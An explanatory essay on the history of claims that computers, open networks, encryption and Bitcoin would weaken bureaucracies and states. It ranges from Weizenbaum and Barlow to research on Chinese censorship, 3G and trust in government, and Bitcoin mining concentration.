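Eugene Burdick, a political scientist and novelist whom Greenfield had once recruited, became the best-known critic of the People Machine. In his 1964 novel *The 480*, well-meaning people with "slide rules and calculating machines" threaten to remake American politics without anyone having voted for it. Burdick assumed that the machine worked, because a campaign can manipulate voters only if it can predict their behavior fairly well. Simulmatics gave little sign that it could.

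The student left objected to the computer as a symbol of a bureaucracy that processed people, a complaint that did not depend on whether computers made accurate predictions. Berkeley used punch cards to register students, and in 1964 protesters there wore the cards and borrowed their printed warning not to "fold, spindle or mutilate." By the end of the decade, students at MIT were protesting against Pool over his Vietnam research. Yet the historian Michael Kramer points out in *History Does Not Compute* that Stewart Brand, a leading figure in the counterculture that came to embrace computers, admired Pool's later books on communication.

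### Weizenbaum's claim that computers prevented change

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written an early chatbot, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that the computer had helped "to entrench and stabilize" existing institutions. People often said that computers had arrived just in time, because government, banks and the military were about to be overwhelmed by paperwork. Weizenbaum agreed about the timing, but thought the computer had saved institutions that might otherwise have had to change.

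For example, if claims at a welfare office pile up faster than clerks can process them, the government might simplify the rules, hand decisions to neighborhoods, or send everybody the same payment. With a computer, it can keep the complicated rules and the central office. Similarly, brokers on the New York Stock Exchange were so far behind on paperwork in 1968 that the exchange closed on Wednesdays for half the year. The exchange then kept growing with the help of computerized records and a central depository, so that share certificates no longer had to move with every trade.

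The weak point in Weizenbaum's argument is his claim that overloaded bureaucracies would have had to reform without computers. An overloaded bureaucracy can instead hire more people and demand more forms, as the Soviet one did.

The best counterexample is the American political party, an old institution that lost power partly because of computers. In 1960 party leaders and local caucuses still chose most of the delegates who picked a presidential nominee, and a candidate needed the party's organization to reach its supporters. Computerized mailing lists later let candidates reach them directly. In 1965 the conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie began copying the names of donors to Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign and putting them on computer tape. With such a list, a candidate whom party leaders disliked could raise money from thousands of strangers. George McGovern, an antiwar Democrat,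 paid for much of his 1972 campaign with small donations by mail.

Computers were one cause among several. Television already let candidates speak to voters directly, and after 1968 the Democrats changed their rules so that primaries mattered much more. But the mailing lists clearly helped outsiders against an established institution, the reverse of what Weizenbaum described.

His claim holds up better if narrowed to say that computers protected institutions whose power rested on records or legal authority that nobody else could obtain. A rival had no use for a welfare department's files because it had no right to pay benefits. But a party's knowledge of who supported it was much easier to copy, and by the late 1960s an outsider with a list of names could rent the computer time to use it.

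## Personal computers and open networks as forces for freedom

By the late 1960s a political outsider could rent time on a computer, and about ten years later a family could buy one. Enthusiasts expected that owning a computer would free people from dependence on the institutions that had monopolized the machines. They also expected that connected computers would carry so much information across borders that dictators would have to give up either economic growth or control over what people knew.

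### From communes to home computers

Thirty years after the punch-card protests at Berkeley, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT promised that the internet would "flatten organizations, globalize society, decentralize control." In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, the Stanford scholar Fred Turner explains how computers went from symbolizing bureaucracy to symbolizing liberation.

Turner distinguishes two groups within the 1960s counterculture. The New Left organized and marched, while the "New Communalists" had given up on politics and expected tools and a change of consciousness to transform society. Tens of thousands of New Communalists left for communes between 1967 and 1970. Stewart Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968. It offered fringed deerskin jackets alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators and Norbert Wiener's writings on cybernetics. Its readers could see a calculator,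 like an axe, as a tool that let a small group manage without a large organization.

Computer hobbyists in California took up the idea that computers could free people. In 1972 the People's Computer Company, which taught programming to the public, complained in its first newsletter that computers were mostly "used to control people instead of to free them." The Altair 8800, a computer kit costing about $400, went on sale in 1975. Its owner could write a program without asking a university computing center for time. A few years later, anyone with a home computer and a printer could produce a newsletter.

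This made people more independent, but only in what they could do alone with the machine. Turner points out that computers and networks don't necessarily make organizations less hierarchical. Employers can use desktop computers to supervise office workers more closely, and retailers can use home computers to collect information about their customers.

### The Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age

*Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) turned the hope into a political program. Dyson and Gilder wrote it with George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler, an adviser to the Republican leader Newt Gingrich. They argued that factories had made standardization and central control profitable, and that computers were reversing this by making it cheap to give each person something different. They expected society to become too complex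 for any central bureaucracy to manage, and government to become smaller, "perhaps by 50 percent or more."

That forecast can be tested against federal spending, which was roughly 20 percent of the American economy in 1994 and roughly 23 percent in 2024. But the four authors did not expect government to shrink by itself. They also called for reforms on a scale not seen since the New Deal, and their defenders can say that Washington never tried them.

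They were more clearly wrong about business. They wrote that cheap knowledge "destroys economies-of-scale," and they had a good example in IBM, which held over half the world computer market in 1980 and then lost ground to start-ups selling personal computers. But software has very large economies of scale. If a program costs $10 million to write and almost nothing to copy, it costs $10 per user with a million users and ten cents with 100 million, so the biggest seller can undercut everyone else.

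Networks give the biggest company a further advantage. A messaging service with 100 members connects 4,950 pairs, while one with 1,000 members connects 499,500. A newcomer therefore has good reason to join the larger service even if the smaller one is better. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, where it handled about 90 percent of American queries.

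Moore (1995) remarked in *PFF's Magna Carta and the new netserfs* that corporations "manage to escape notice" in the manifesto's attack on bureaucracy. This was a little unfair, because Dyson and her colleagues did mention corporate bureaucracies and wanted stronger use of antitrust law. But they also wanted telephone and cable companies to be free to build a network together, and called stopping them "socially elitist".

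### Barlow's declaration of independence

*A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) went further than the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" and denied that governments had any sovereignty over cyberspace. John Perry Barlow, a former cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. He wrote the declaration in response to a telecommunications law that President Clinton signed in February 1996, which threatened heavy fines for indecency on the internet. Barlow also told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear."

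He reasoned that law depends on physical force and that cyberspace contains no bodies to coerce. Yet he also wrote that internet users would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies," which undoes most of the argument. Every user has a body, every server is in some country, and courts can reach a company's employees and bank accounts.

In November 2000, a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo replied that it could not tell who was French. The court's experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French visitors from their internet addresses alone. Yahoo, which had a subsidiary in France, soon banned most such items from its auctions, though it denied that the ruling was the reason.

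In June 1997, the Supreme Court ruled that the indecency rules that had angered Barlow violated the First Amendment, and struck them down. Americans thus kept their freedom online through a constitution and a court, which were part of the kind of government Barlow had told to leave.

He stood by the declaration twenty years later. Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) suggests copyright was perhaps his strongest example. Courts shut down the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, but people kept sharing music by other means. This supports a narrower version of his claim, that governments have trouble stopping something when millions of people want to do it and no single company has to take part.

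### The Californian ideology and public money

The best-known attack on these ideas is *The Californian Ideology*, an essay by the British media theorists Barbrook and Cameron, first published in 1995. It described a fusion of "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies." Left-wing enthusiasts expected the internet to create an "electronic agora," where everyone could speak and people would share what they made, while right-wing enthusiasts expected an electronic marketplace. Barbrook and Cameron complained that the Californians believed in both of these different societies at once because they assumed the technology would deliver whatever they hoped for. Hostility to government united the two sides, since the left disliked the state for funding wars and the right disliked it for regulating business.

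Barbrook and Cameron also accused the Californians of ignoring the poverty and racism around them. Turner disputes their claim that defeated hippies had come to accept the market. He shows that the New Communalists had preferred technology and enterprise to politics from the beginning, which makes their later alliance with Gingrich's Republicans less surprising.

Dyson and her colleagues had written that no political coalition "ever subsidized or 'planned'" universal access to personal computing. Barbrook and Cameron's most effective point was that the American government had paid for computing for decades, mostly through the defense budget, and that the internet depended almost completely on federal money for its first twenty years. They also credited hobbyists, who built the first personal computers for themselves and shared their programs freely. In their view, computing had always been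 part of a mixed economy, and the only choice was what kind of mixture to have.

Historical research supports them on the funding. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) traces the early internet to ARPA, the Defense Department research agency that President Eisenhower created after the Soviet Union launched *Sputnik*. ARPA's computing office had about $12 million in 1963, less than 5 percent of the agency's budget. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who wanted people and computers to think together. He told the military it needed interactive computing for command and control. He believed this, but he also used the money to gather researchers who shared his vision. Later, the government's civilian science agency ran the main American backbone of the internet and restricted commercial traffic on it until the early 1990s.

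The government funding refutes the claim that open networks arose because the state stayed away, but not the forecast that computers would free individuals, because a government can pay for something that later weakens it. Russell's account even slightly supports the libertarians, since it shows officials giving researchers large sums and leaving them alone. The forecast of an electronic marketplace has partly come true, though in a form its supporters did not expect. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, describe how it changed into "platform capitalism and a surveillance economy."

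### The dictator's dilemma

American conservatives had meanwhile reached a similar hope by a different argument. George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state, made it in *Foreign Affairs* in 1985 and again in a speech in Paris the next year. In *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, he argued that economic growth increasingly depended on computers and data, which scientists and businesses could use well only if information moved freely. But communist governments stayed in power by controlling information. They therefore faced an "agonizing choice" between opening their societies and falling further behind the West, though Shultz added that they might not really have a choice.

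In another speech, *Address by Secretary of State Shultz*, Shultz asked how a government that locked up its photocopiers could exploit the personal computer. A newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society (1985) went further, presenting large, expensive computers as the only defense against the "total dissolution of the Soviet State." In its hypothetical example, a Soviet student borrows a desktop computer to solve some differential equations and print a hundred copies of Orwell's *1984*.

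Reagan repeated the argument in London in June 1989, just over a week after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. He predicted that the "David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. According to Learning on Screen's *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989), he said communications technology had started an irrepressible march toward democracy in the communist world. The Berlin Wall opened five months later, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

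The timing made the forecast look better than it was. Soviet industry had fallen behind, and Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship partly to revive the economy, but very few Soviet citizens owned a computer. Most learned about their government's failures from newspapers and television that Gorbachev had allowed to report them. Foreign media did not always weaken communist governments either. In a 2009 study, Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those who could not, and found that viewers were more satisfied with the communist regime. Many watched for entertainment, which made life under the regime more bearable.

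Early statistics were also encouraging. In a RAND study quoted in *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma* (2001), Christopher Kedzie reported a strong correlation between networked communications and democracy. But rich democracies had connected first, so the correlation could not show that networks had made any country democratic.

President Clinton then applied the argument to China, whose entry into the World Trade Organization he supported. In a March 2000 speech at Johns Hopkins University, he joked that trying to control the internet there was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* identifies the speech as the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would lead to political liberalization. He was less certain in public than people remember, and had admitted a week earlier that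 nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years, according to USInfo's *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000).

*Who's afraid of the WTO*, a 2001 column in The Japan Times, mocked Clinton for promising to release "forces that no totalitarian operation can control," and wondered how he thought Chinese leaders would react when they read the speech. This was a good objection, because leaders who hear for fifteen years that a technology will destroy them have a motive and the time to prepare.

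### How China separated commerce from politics

Shultz called China "a fascinating test." Its output per person rose from under $1,000 in 2000 to more than $13,000 in 2024. By then over a billion of its people were online, and the Communist Party was still firmly in power.

Chinese officials found ways to let useful information through while blocking dangerous information, which the dilemma assumes is impossible. International traffic passes through a few gateways run by state-owned carriers. When someone in Shanghai types the name of a banned foreign newspaper, the filter can send back a false numerical address, so the browser looks in the wrong place. It can also discard traffic to certain addresses. If it finds a forbidden word or site name, it can send both computers a forged message telling them to end the connection. An order for machine parts contains no forbidden words, so it goes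 through. In 2006 Richard Clayton and colleagues at Cambridge showed that two computers could stay connected if both ignored the forged messages, but ordinary users do not set up their computers that way.

Inside China, the government relies mainly on companies to censor the internet. A social media service needs a license and can lose it for carrying banned material, so the company pays staff to delete posts. The government blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010. Chinese companies supplied substitutes that were convenient and often very good, so most people had no practical reason to miss the foreign services.

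People can get around the filter with a virtual private network, or VPN, which sends encrypted traffic to a computer abroad that fetches the blocked page. Multinational companies can get approved VPNs, and many students and professionals use unapproved ones. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that these workarounds help the system last. The little extra time and money they require is enough to keep most people away from banned material, while those determined to get it, who might otherwise be angriest about the filter, still can. Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, give a related explanation. In their model, a dictator stays in power by convincing the public that he is competent. To do this, he can censor the media or buy the support of the informed elite, and he can also pay for propaganda and police.

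### What the censors deleted

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a way to see what Chinese censors were trying to prevent. In 2011 they collected more than 11 million posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services, copying many before the censors reached them. When they checked the posts again later, about 13 percent had disappeared.

They reported in 2013 that posts harshly criticizing officials and policies were about as likely to survive as posts praising them, although they had expected censors to remove criticism of the government. The censors concentrated on posts connected with events that had brought people together or might do so. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, a rumor that iodized salt protected against radiation sent crowds to the shops, and censors deleted many posts about salt. They deleted posts about protests whether the writer supported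 the protesters or the government.

Comparing surviving posts with deleted ones can mislead if the two groups differ in some hidden way. For a second study, published in 2014, the researchers therefore wrote their own posts, varied the content at random, and submitted them to 100 sites. They found the same pattern. They also set up a social media site to learn what options censorship software gave its operators.

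In 2019, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky challenged the interpretation. They argued that some of the surviving criticism came from public consultations, in which officials had invited comments on a policy, and that uninvited criticism was more likely to be censored. The rules have also tightened since 2011. From 2013, someone who posted a false statement that others forwarded 500 times could go to prison for defamation. The evidence that the censors cared most about crowds is stronger than the evidence that they tolerated criticism.

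They also did not fully succeed in preventing crowds. In a 2024 study of 13.2 billion posts on the Chinese service Sina Weibo, Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu found that protests and strikes became more likely to spread from one city to another as the two cities became more closely connected on the service. The posts contained hardly any instructions for organizing a protest, so reading that workers elsewhere had walked out was apparently enough to prompt others to act. These protests were mostly about wages, pollution or corrupt local officials, and they did not threaten the Party's rule.

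### Free access for Beijing students

Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether China's internet filter was what kept its citizens loyal. They followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months from late 2015, and gave a randomly chosen group free use of a VPN-like tool that opened the uncensored internet. Nearly half of that group never activated the tool, and almost none of those who did spent time on the foreign news sites it unblocked.

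For several months, the researchers also sent some students quizzes with small cash prizes. The answers were in articles on sites such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students began to read foreign news and continued after the prizes stopped. They learned about events that Chinese media had concealed, trusted their government less, and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. When the free service ended, they were more willing to pay to keep it.

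The information influenced people once it reached them, but most had not looked for it. Someone who has never read an uncensored newspaper cannot easily judge what it would be worth. Students also told their roommates little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put both results into a simple model and concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained free access. Their subjects were well educated and lived in the capital, so a cross-section of the population might have shown even less interest.

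Sudden events have led some Chinese internet users to get around censorship. When the government blocked Instagram without warning during the Hong Kong protests of September 2014, millions of people in China lost access to an app they already used. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many got VPNs to reach their photographs and then also joined Twitter and Facebook, where they came across political news. Keng-Chi Chang and colleagues later found a similar rise in people getting around the filter during the first coronavirus lockdowns in 2020, when many urgently wanted information.

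### Mobile internet and trust in government

China is only one country, and its government is unusually capable. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied 116 countries, using Gallup surveys of 840,537 people between 2008 and 2017. Fast mobile internet (3G) reached different regions at different times, so they tested whether confidence in government fell as coverage arrived in a region, compared with regions where coverage had not changed. Governments and phone companies choose where to build, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore also used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction but has no obvious connection with politics.

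Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage lowered confidence in the national government by about six percentage points. The effect appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet, and was strongest where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet. People with 3G were also more likely to notice real corruption. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G coverage.

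These results support Shultz's view of the effect of information but contradict his view of whether a dictator can stop it. They also show that lower trust does not necessarily favor liberal democracy. As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not benefit.

In a 2023 review of 496 studies of digital media and politics, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found a similar division. Studies of autocracies and new democracies often linked digital media to more political participation and better access to information, while studies of established democracies more often found falling trust, growing polarization and more support for populists. Few of the studies could separate cause from correlation, but the findings of those that could were broadly consistent with the rest. Part of the division comes from how people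 label the results, since falling trust in government counts as harm in Sweden but was what Reagan hoped for in the Soviet Union.

Few of these studies measured whether a political order changed. Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann did so in 2015. They found that the autocracies that most wanted to suppress independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet, the reverse of what the dilemma predicts. They also found that countries with more internet use were no more likely to move toward democracy. They used broad national measures covering roughly the first two decades of the public internet, so they could have missed smaller effects.

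### When networks did weaken rulers

Networks have helped bring down governments where people already had a reason to act. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phone coverage across Africa between 1998 and 2012 led to more protest during economic downturns, but made little difference when the economy was doing well.

A network also helps opponents more before the ruler has learned to control it. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the protests that followed Russia's disputed election of December 2011. VK, the main Russian social network, started among students in St. Petersburg, who spread it to friends at home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the founder's university while he was there therefore had more users later. The researchers used this chance variation to estimate that 10 percent more VK users increased the number of protesters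 by 19 percent. VK had made it easier for people who were already angry to find one another. The spread of opposition ideas did not explain the result, since VK had if anything increased support for the government. Owners friendly to the Kremlin took control of the company in 2014.

Once a crowd has gathered, the outcome depends largely on what the army and security forces do. In January 2011 the Egyptian government shut down almost the whole internet, and the protests grew. President Hosni Mubarak fell two weeks later, after the army declined to save him. In 2013 the army took power itself. In Belarus in 2020, protesters used the messaging service Telegram to organize some of the largest demonstrations in the country's history. The security forces stayed loyal to President Alexander Lukashenko, and he remained in office.

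Suddenly cutting off access can also bring people into the streets. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media services in September 2025, when many young people were already angry about corruption. Police killed 19 people on the first day of major protests, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to debate who should lead an interim government. Nepal was a democracy with competitive elections, so its government lacked the internet filter and the control over police and courts that China's government has.

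Shultz's dilemma does return when a government cannot block the traffic it fears without also blocking traffic it needs. In April 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram, which moved its service onto cloud computers owned by Amazon and Google. The regulator then blocked more than 15 million internet addresses, and Russian shops and other businesses that used the same clouds lost service. Telegram kept working. The government lifted the ban in 2020, then built better filters and promoted domestic replacements. By September 2025 it had restricted calls on Telegram and WhatsApp and required sellers to install a Russian messaging app, Max, on every new phone.

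## Encryption and digital money as limits on the state

Governments that brought the internet under control usually did so by pressuring someone, such as a phone carrier or an app company. The cypherpunks, a group of programmers and mathematicians who began meeting near San Francisco in 1992, wanted to leave governments with nobody to pressure. They relied on the mathematics of encryption, unlike Barlow, who relied on the absence of bodies in cyberspace. They reasoned that a state unable to read messages or stop payments would lose much of its power to tax and coerce.

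### The cypherpunks' forecast

Timothy May, who had worked at Intel, wrote the movement's founding text, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, in mid-1988. He predicted that people would do business over networks without learning each other's legal names, and that this would transform "the ability to tax and control economic interactions." He expected a trader's reputation under a false name to matter more than a credit rating. May granted that criminals would use the same tools, even to run markets for assassinations, but he thought this would not stop them from spreading. He later explained in *Cyphernomicon* that he had deliberately imitated the style of the *Communist Manifesto*.

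In March 1993, Hughes made a more modest argument in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. When he bought a magazine with cash, the clerk didn't need to know who he was, and he wanted electronic payments to work the same way. He believed nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system. But he wrote that privacy would become widespread only as part of "a social contract," because it depends on other people using the same systems.

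In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), Davidson and Rees-Mogg turned the idea into a forecast of the end of the nation-state. Tax collectors would find it almost impossible to trace encrypted transactions. Skilled people could earn and spend money online, so governments would have to compete for them as customers. Private "cybermoney" would replace state currencies, which would also stop governments from raising money through inflation. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected governments' capacity to tax to fall by 50 to 70 percent, and they foresaw a vast online economy with "no cybertaxes" by 2025.

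Taxes did not disappear as the online economy became vast. In the rich countries of the OECD, they were about a third of national income in the late 1990s and about 34 percent in 2024. The forecast depended on people earning and spending most of their money where officials could not see it. A hospital pays its nurses through a bank, deducts tax from their wages and cannot move online. A programmer with foreign clients can hide more income, but most workers are in the nurses' position. Engelsberg Ideas' *The march of the sovereign individuals* describes Davidson and Rees-Mogg as die-hard followers of Hayek who could barely conceal their glee at government becoming obsolete.

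### What encryption and signatures guarantee

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key first. Public-key encryption removed this need by giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it.

A toy version of RSA, the best-known method, shows how this works. Ben multiplies the prime numbers 3 and 11 to get 33. He publishes 33 and 3 as his public key and keeps 7 secret. To send him the number 4, Ana raises it to the third power to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Ben raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper can calculate Ben's secret 7 only by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. This is easy for 33, but real keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits.

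A digital signature uses the keys in the opposite order. Ben raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as his signature on the number 4. Anyone can raise 16 to the third power, divide by 33 and get back 4 as the remainder, which shows that the signer knew the secret number.

With keys of realistic size, outsiders cannot read Ben's messages or forge his signature. But Ana still needs somebody, usually a company, to vouch that the public key belongs to Ben. Encryption also does not hide who is writing to whom or stop the police from seizing Ben's phone.

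Even the mathematics rests on the unproven assumption that large numbers are hard to factor. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

In the 1990s, the American government tried to limit strong encryption by treating it as a weapon for export purposes. It had largely given up by 2000, and billions of people now use strong encryption whenever they open a bank's website. The cypherpunks won this fight, but their victory had little effect on taxation, because tax offices rely on reports from employers and banks and rarely need to read people's messages.

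### A payment and an attempt to reverse it

Digital money can be copied, so its owner could spend it twice. DigiCash, founded by the cryptographer David Chaum, solved this in the 1990s by having a bank check every coin, but the company went bankrupt in 1998. In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed Bitcoin, which replaces the bank with a public ledger that thousands of computers store and check. Despite the cypherpunks' emphasis on secrecy, this ledger is unencrypted and anyone can read every payment, though it lists addresses (strings of characters) instead of names.

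Suppose Ana buys a motorcycle from Ben for a tenth of a bitcoin. Her software writes a message moving that amount from her address to his, signs it with her private key and sends it to the network. Other computers check the signature and confirm that she has not already spent the money. The signature check would stop a forger who lacked her key, but not a thief who had copied it or a robber who forced her to sign.

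The payment then has to enter the ledger. Computers called miners gather a few thousand payments into a block, which also contains a fingerprint of the block before it. They run the block through a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a number that looks random. If the result is above a set target, the miner changes a spare number in the block and tries again. Under this system, called proof of work, finding a low enough result takes an enormous number of attempts, but anybody can check it with one calculation. The successful miner earns new bitcoins and the users' fees, and the software adjusts the target so that a new block appears about every ten minutes.

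Ben waits an hour, until the ledger contains six blocks, counting the one with his payment, and hands over the motorcycle. Ana then tries to cheat him by signing a second message that sends the same money to another address of her own. The other computers reject it because she has already spent the money. The network accepts the chain with the most computing work behind it, so to succeed she must build a replacement chain from the block before Ben's payment, faster than everyone else extends the existing one.

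If Ana controls a share *q* of all the computing power and starts six blocks behind, her chance of ever catching up is (*q* / (1 − *q*))^6, as long as *q* is below one half:

- **10 percent of the power:** about 1 in 530,000
- **30 percent:** about 1 in 160
- **45 percent:** about 30 percent

She can improve these odds by secretly starting her chain when she pays. With more than half the computing power she is certain to succeed eventually, which is why people call this a 51 percent attack. Even then she could not forge Ben's signature or spend his other coins.

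The formula gives the difficulty of cheating for a given *q*, but whether *q* stays small depends on who buys the machines and who supplies their electricity. The ledger also doesn't help Ana if she pays honestly and the motorcycle doesn't run. She has no bank to ask for a refund, so she needs a court and Ben's real name.

### Exchanges, identity checks and tracing

Someone who holds bitcoin probably needs ordinary money to pay the rent, and gets it by selling the bitcoin on an exchange. The exchange needs a bank account and usually a license, and regulators can require it to check its customers' identities. Many customers also leave their coins with the exchange, which holds the private keys. A court can order an exchange to freeze an account, even though it cannot reverse a payment in the ledger.

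Makarov and Schoar (2022), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, measured how much Bitcoin depends on such companies. They estimated that 90 percent of the recorded volume had no economic meaning, much of it from people moving coins between their own addresses to make them harder to trace. Exchanges and similar businesses accounted for 75 percent of the remaining volume from 2015 onward, mostly through trading and speculation. Illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 percent.

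The public ledger also helps investigators. If Ana combines coins from two addresses in one payment, she normally needs the keys to both, so tracing software treats both addresses as hers. If she bought the coins at one address from an exchange that knows her name, investigators can link her name to the other address too. Cash leaves no comparable record. In 2022 American agents recovered about 94,000 bitcoins stolen from the exchange Bitfinex six years earlier. They had followed the coins through the ledger and found the private keys in a suspect's online storage account, so they did not have to break Bitcoin's cryptography.

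A careful user can still avoid much of this. Makarov and Schoar studied payments around Hydra Market, one of the largest illegal online markets, and found that most went through exchanges without identity checks or through short-lived addresses. Exchanges that checked identities then received some of the money indirectly. They argued that keeping such money out would require somebody to approve every transaction, which would restore the trusted authority Bitcoin was meant to eliminate.

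### Who builds the blocks and who owns the coins

A miner with a millionth of the world's computing power would find a block about once every 19 years. Most miners therefore join pools, which combine their work and share the rewards. The pool's operator usually decides which payments go into a block. Makarov and Schoar traced rewards from the pools to their members and found that about 50 miners, 0.1 percent of the total, controlled close to half the computing power.

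Bitcoin mining remains concentrated in a few pools. Two of them, Foundry USA and AntPool, had about 43 percent of the computing power in November 2025, according to *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025). *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, published by the mining-equipment seller D-Central, puts the top three pools' share of blocks over a recent year at 58 percent. b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) gives a higher estimate, with six pools producing more than 95 percent of blocks, because it counts pools that seem to work for AntPool as part of AntPool.

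A pool's power is weaker than its share suggests, because its members can leave. When a pool called GHash.io reached about half of all computing power in June 2014, enough miners left to reduce its share. Blocking a payment is also difficult. If pools with 99 percent of the power ignored Ana's payment, the other 1 percent would include it after about 100 blocks on average, or 17 hours. To keep it out permanently, miners with a majority of the power would have to reject every block that contained it.

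*Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) provides evidence from 124,395 blocks mined between June 2024 and November 2026 that ordinary users had little influence over which valid transactions were included in blocks. When pools with half the computing power had begun to accept transactions carrying large amounts of extra data, 69 percent of the network's reachable computers still did not pass them on by default. Before that change, just two pools had mined more than 12,000 such transactions, so a sender needed only one willing pool to include a transaction.

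However, users could wait a long time for changes that brought pools little money. Rules protecting people on Lightning, a faster payment network built on Bitcoin, were out for 8 to 20 months before pools with half the computing power adopted them. AntPool and eight pools whose blocks resemble its own mined 31 percent of the blocks in Kumar's data. The eight lowered their minimum fee within 11 days of AntPool, but seven never adopted the Lightning rules that AntPool adopted, so AntPool probably does not control everything they mine.

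Ownership is concentrated too. Makarov and Schoar estimated that individual investors held 8.5 million bitcoins at the end of 2020, and that the top 10,000 investors held about 5 million of these. Exchanges and other intermediaries held another 5.5 million for customers. In *Crypto-Microeconomics*, Hussain, Ahmad and Rehmani (2026) found, using July 2025 data, that service companies held 75 percent of the coins that could be attributed to a type of owner. Their sample covers only about 945,000 of nearly 20 million bitcoins, and a single company held more than a quarter of it, so the 75 percent is a poor guide to Bitcoin as a whole.

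Large owners of a proof-of-work currency get no extra votes on what enters its ledger, because votes depend on computing power. But they have money to spend on politics. Fairshake, a political fund backed by the American cryptocurrency industry, and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections.

### China's ban and America's embrace

In May and June 2021 the Chinese government ordered Bitcoin miners to stop, which was the hardest test of the idea that nobody can shut down a dispersed system. Based on where miners sold their coins, Makarov and Schoar estimated that China had 60 to 80 percent of mining capacity between 2015 and April 2020. The network's computing power fell by about half within weeks of the order, and blocks came more slowly until the software made mining easier. Payments continued, and by the end of the year the computing power had recovered, with many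 of the machines in the United States and Kazakhstan.

China's measured share of the world's mining capacity fell to zero in June and July and was back at 22 percent in August, according to figures in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025). According to the study, miners were unlikely to have been hiding their location. But rebuilding a fifth of the world's capacity in a month seems implausible, so some miners probably never stopped. Either way, the state drove out most of the industry without stopping the ledger. A ban by many governments at once would be a harder test.

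The American government, meanwhile, went from distrusting digital money to promoting it. In 2022 it imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where payments come from, and in 2023 its securities regulator sued Coinbase, the country's largest exchange. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the regulator dropped the case. Trump pardoned Ross Ulbricht, who was serving a life sentence for running Silk Road, a website where people bought drugs with bitcoin. In March 2025 he ordered the government to keep its bitcoins as a strategic reserve. The government had confiscated most of those coins from criminals, which is evidence that the state can still seize digital money.

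In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins. These are digital tokens that a company promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Issuers must be able to freeze tokens when the law requires it, and must back them with safe assets such as cash and short-term US government debt. More demand for stablecoins abroad therefore means more lending to the US government.

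Washington has officially approved Bitcoin as an investment, but it has been much less friendly to the anonymity that May valued in digital money. It lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025 after losing in an appeals court, but that August a jury convicted one of the program's developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. American exchanges must also report their customers' sales to the tax authority, starting with those made in 2025.

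### Golumbia's charge and the dissidents' reply

David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture, argued in *The Politics of Bitcoin: Software as Right-Wing Extremism* (2016) that the software carries the politics of the people who made it. Many Bitcoin enthusiasts describe inflation as theft by central banks, a belief Golumbia traced to conspiracy theories about the Federal Reserve that had circulated for decades on the American far right. He worried that people who would have rejected these ideas in a pamphlet absorbed them along with an exciting technology, though he did not think every Bitcoin user was right-wing.

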